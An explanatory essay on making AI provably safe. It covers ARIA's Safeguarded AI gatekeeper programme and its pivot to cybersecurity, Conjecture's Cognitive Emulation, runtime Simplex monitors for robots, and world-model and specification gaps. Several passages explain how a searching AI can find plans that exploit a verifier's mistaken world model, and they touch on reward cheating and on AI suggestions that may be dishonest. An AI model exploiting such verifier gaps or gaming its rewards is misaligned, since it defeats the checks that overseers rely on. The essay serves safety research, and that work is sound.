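The programme belongs to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and Dalrymple was its first director. Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". The programme had £59 million and three parts, two of which have since changed completely:

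| Part | Original plan | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs | Expanded, with £18 million moved from machine learning |
| Machine learning | Develop AI systems that use the tools | Cancelled |
| Applications | Guarantees for physical systems such as power grids and supply chains | Second phase cancelled, new focus on cybersecurity |

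In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced two of the nine research teams working on applications. By November, general-purpose AI had improved so quickly that Dalrymple expected it to gain most of the necessary abilities without special training. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls thinking that ARIA would probably not have selected any of the machine learning teams that were about to apply.

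The programme has also moved away from the gatekeeper plan. According to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, events disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from AI that its operator puts behind one. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient, starting with software that attackers can't break into.

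ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), describes an eight-week cycle. Teams spend six weeks building a piece of software and proving its security properties, a separate team spends a week trying to break it, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target.

The programme runs until the end of 2027, and ARIA is still building and testing the main set of tools. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that several of the theory projects have finished. A team from the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built mathematical models of those chains. A gatekeeper would need these parts, but ARIA has not yet demonstrated a powerful AI controlling real infrastructure behind a gatekeeper.

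### Making the opaque part smaller

Another proposal, Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), aims to build powerful AI with less opaque computation. Conjecture, an AI company, uses "Magic" to mean any computation that works for reasons nobody understands. It accepts that useful systems will need some Magic, but wants developers to use as little as possible and to record where it is. The proposal follows the example of the programming language Rust, in which programmers must mark the sections of code that the usual memory protections don't cover.

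The rest of the system would reason in steps that people can follow and would have roughly human abilities. For instance, Conjecture wants a chess program that is good at chess for the same reasons people are. It would consider the approach a success if an organisation could replace its staff with such systems and still work in much the same way. Existing laws and institutions are based on human abilities and the kinds of mistakes people make, so they should work better for these systems than for an AI whose abilities and mistakes are unfamiliar.

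Critics reply that people with ordinary abilities do a lot of harm, and that society has not learned how to make powerful companies behave safely. Developers would also have to understand what makes people safe before they could copy it. Conjecture, which does not regard people as inherently safe, argues that we have long experience of the conditions in which human thinking works tolerably well and no such experience with the alternatives.

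A record of every opaque part would help anyone writing an assurance case, but it would not limit what those parts can control. Even if the delivery robot's only remaining "Magic" were its obstacle detector, the robot could still run someone over.

Conjecture conceded that its approach would be slower. It compared the chess computer Deep Blue, which took a lot of work to build by hand, with AlphaZero, which was simpler in some ways and much stronger. It also withheld most technical details because other companies were racing to build more powerful AI, so outsiders had no working system to evaluate. Since 2023, the leading AI companies have kept adding new abilities to their systems mainly by training large opaque models, which Conjecture wanted to avoid.

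### Redesigning the surroundings

Some tasks need opaque judgement only because of where they take place. A network that recognises pedestrians is necessary on a pavement, but not on a fenced track. Many driverless metro lines already work this way, with barriers that keep people off the rails.

One proposal from the field of formal verification would extend this approach to whole sections of the economy. Its main example is a factory with no human workers. The designers would lay out fixed routes with markers that simple sensors can detect, so the machines might not need cameras. The machines would communicate in a precise artificial language instead of English. Since no people would be inside, they wouldn't need to predict human behaviour. People would deal with the factory only through an outer interface, where they place orders and collect goods.

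Computer chips are a precedent. The voltage in a wire can take any value, which makes it hard to reason about. Electrical engineers therefore designed circuits that push voltages towards two extremes, and everyone else can treat them as ones and zeros. Cosmic rays occasionally flip a bit, but so rarely that programmers can usually ignore them.

This arrangement also reduces the number of specifications that people have to get right. If a proof covers the whole factory, it will fail when what one machine provides doesn't match what another requires. Mistakes can then remain only at the outer interface and in the assumptions about the underlying physical world. Several factories could combine into a larger one, whose finished product may be easier to specify than that product's components.

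The outer interface is still difficult to specify. The specification has to cover everything that could harm people outside, such as toxic fumes leaking through the walls, and someone has to think of each item. Sabotage or a fire could also break the assumptions that made the inside simple, and the machines might then need the flexible judgement that the designers left out. Rebuilding is also expensive, and it wouldn't work for many jobs, such as delivery, where the robot has to go to customers' homes.

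### Foundation models in vehicles and robots

For machines that must work among people, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining many of the methods that engineers have tried separately. It covers vehicles, drones and robots that use *foundation models*, which are large networks trained on broad data, such as language models and models that interpret images. The researchers consider it unrealistic to prove that an entire foundation model is correct. They propose that engineers instead limit how the rest of the machine uses the model's outputs, and verify the parts for which they can write a precise specification.

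In their design, a foundation model turns camera images and other sensor data into an explicit list of objects, positions and relationships, which legible software then reasons about. With each label, such as "pedestrian", the perception system should also report the evidence for it, how uncertain it is, when and where it applies, and the conditions in which the model is reliable. If those conditions don't hold, the system should report "unknown".

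Uber's software in Tempe treated each new label it gave the woman as certain. An interface that reported the system's uncertainty would have given engineers better information to base rules on, but they would still have had to write those rules.

Contracts connect the parts of the machine, and a Simplex monitor checks it during operation, with a verified controller as backup. Tests determine how uncertain or how close to danger the machine may get before the backup takes over. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold set by testing has no formal guarantee, even if the monitor's logic does.

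Foundation models would also help engineers write tests, under similar restrictions. TARGET, an existing system, uses a model to translate traffic laws into a small formal language. Ordinary software then checks the translation and turns it into simulated driving tests, so engineers can trace each test back to a specific law. SAFE, another existing system, does much the same with accident reports and crash sketches.

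This is a research agenda, and no one has yet built the complete design. The list of objects is its most vulnerable part, because a child that the foundation model fails to notice will be missing from the list. The backup therefore needs its own way to detect obstacles, as in Perception Simplex.

### When the world model is wrong

The power grid has a similar weakness. Suppose the battery performs badly in cold weather, so its real chance of failure is 20% instead of 0.1%. The chance of a shortage is then 2.0%, almost five times as high as under the existing schedule. The verifier's proof is still valid, because it only concerns the world model.

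Some errors in the model matter less because the specification compares two schedules. If the model leaves out a storm that would cut the region's main power line, both schedules are more dangerous than they look by about the same amount, so the error mostly cancels out. Errors about whatever the AI wants to change do not cancel out.

Dangerous plans may pass the verifier more often than they would by chance. An AI that searches thousands of schedules for the cheapest one that passes will tend to find those whose risks the world model underestimates. A Go program's search tends to pick overrated moves for the same reason. If the world model is itself a trained network, the designers have moved the opaque component from the planner into the verifier's assumptions, where its errors can lead the verifier to approve a dangerous plan.

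One remedy is to give the verifier a range instead of a single number. If engineers know only that the battery's failure rate is between 0.1% and 20%, the verifier must use 20% and reject the change. Ammann wants ARIA's tools to represent this kind of uncertainty as well as ordinary probabilities. But the verifier will also reject many good plans, as the TaxiNet shields did when their sets of possible positions were large.

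Engineers can then work out which facts they need. In this example, the change is acceptable for any battery failure rate up to 1%, the same as for a gas plant. By the 3/F rule, they could show with 95% confidence that the rate is this low after about 300 evenings without a failure, provided those evenings include enough cold ones. Rare events are harder, because a once-in-fifty-years storm may hit a grid before anyone has collected data on one.

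ARIA also plans to monitor whether new observations fit the world model. This would reveal a battery that has been losing charge for weeks, but would give no warning of one that fails for the first time at the evening peak.

### Deciding what counts as harm

A power shortage is fairly easy to define in megawatts, but that leaves out who loses power. The same shortage could close a shopping centre or stop a ventilator in someone's home. Engineers can add rules for hospitals, pollution and prices, and they might eventually cover most of what matters for a power grid. But nobody knows how to write a mathematical definition of harm for an assistant that advises millions of people on their health, money and relationships.

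Comparing each action with doing nothing makes the task easier, because the specification doesn't have to describe an ideal outcome. Ammann gives a limit relative to doing nothing as an example. But the result depends on what counts as doing nothing. Suppose a specification lets each change raise the risk of a shortage by at most 0.1 percentage points. Ten changes in a row could raise it by a full percentage point if the verifier compares each one with the schedule left by the last. A fixed baseline prevents this, but it becomes less relevant as the grid changes. And if the existing schedule is already likely to lead to a blackout, a plan that is only slightly less dangerous will pass.

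How much risk to accept is also partly a political choice. A proof can confirm that a schedule stays within the agreed limit, but it can't show that the limit is fair. People who live near a gas plant may want it closed even if that makes power shortages more likely, while people who depend on electric medical equipment may want it to stay open. ARIA is funding research into how affected groups could debate such choices and how to combine their preferences.

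These difficulties are a reason to use verifiers first for narrow tasks. Dalrymple's original programme focused on electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials, where organisations already have targets and limits. This approach leaves out the general-purpose systems whose power motivated the proposal.

### What cheaper proofs change

Until recently, the amount of work needed to verify software seemed a decisive objection to these proposals. According to ARIA, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in the seL4 operating system kernel took about 27 person-years, or about 340 lines per person per year. A large program has millions of lines.

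AI has greatly weakened this objection for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or nearly 1.5 million per library. They concern the compiled code that computers run, so they don't rely on the compiler being correct.

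Formal proof may also improve how AI learns to program. Dalrymple points out that a proof, unlike a set of unit tests, has to cover every case, so a training reward based on proofs is much harder to cheat.

Writing specifications has not become easier at the same rate. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark in which existing AI models wrote verified programs for 27% of tasks in Lean and 82% in Dafny, another verification language. Every task came with a finished specification, so the benchmark did not test whether the models could work out what a program should do. ARIA pays a separate team to attack its verified software because a specification may be incomplete, or attackers may use a route nobody considered.

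Ammann expects human effort to shift from proofs to specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. AI can help by suggesting unusual cases or pointing out hidden assumptions. Although a kernel can check a proof, it can't check whether these suggestions are honest or complete. Ammann therefore counts the AI's own reliability and alignment among the programme's open questions.

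Even perfect software would leave many attacks possible. ARIA estimates that attacks relying only on faulty code account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest involve methods such as tricking an employee into revealing a password. Software is also the easiest case for proof, because people designed its rules and can write them down exactly. A better prover can work out the consequences of a world model of a power grid faster, but someone still has to measure how the battery behaves in the cold.

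### Competition from less constrained AI

A developer who uses a verifier has to build a world model, agree on a specification and accept that the verifier will sometimes reject a good plan. A competitor who doesn't use one can sell a more capable product sooner. Conjecture's approach has the same disadvantage, and so does CaMeL, which completes fewer tasks than an unprotected agent.

Making proofs easier to produce reduces this handicap. A guarantee may even be an advantage in fields where operators won't otherwise let an AI act without a person approving each step. Ammann expects verified AI to be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year in areas such as grid balancing and supply chains. If a verifier lets a grid operator respond in seconds instead of waiting for an engineer, the operator has a commercial reason to buy it.

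The makers of general-purpose assistants have less reason to adopt verifiers. Their customers already use these products without guarantees, and no one can yet write the specification that a guarantee would need. A law could require verifiers for particular uses, such as controlling a power station, where regulators already inspect equipment. Such a rule would be much harder to enforce on everyone who can run a capable downloaded model on their own computer.
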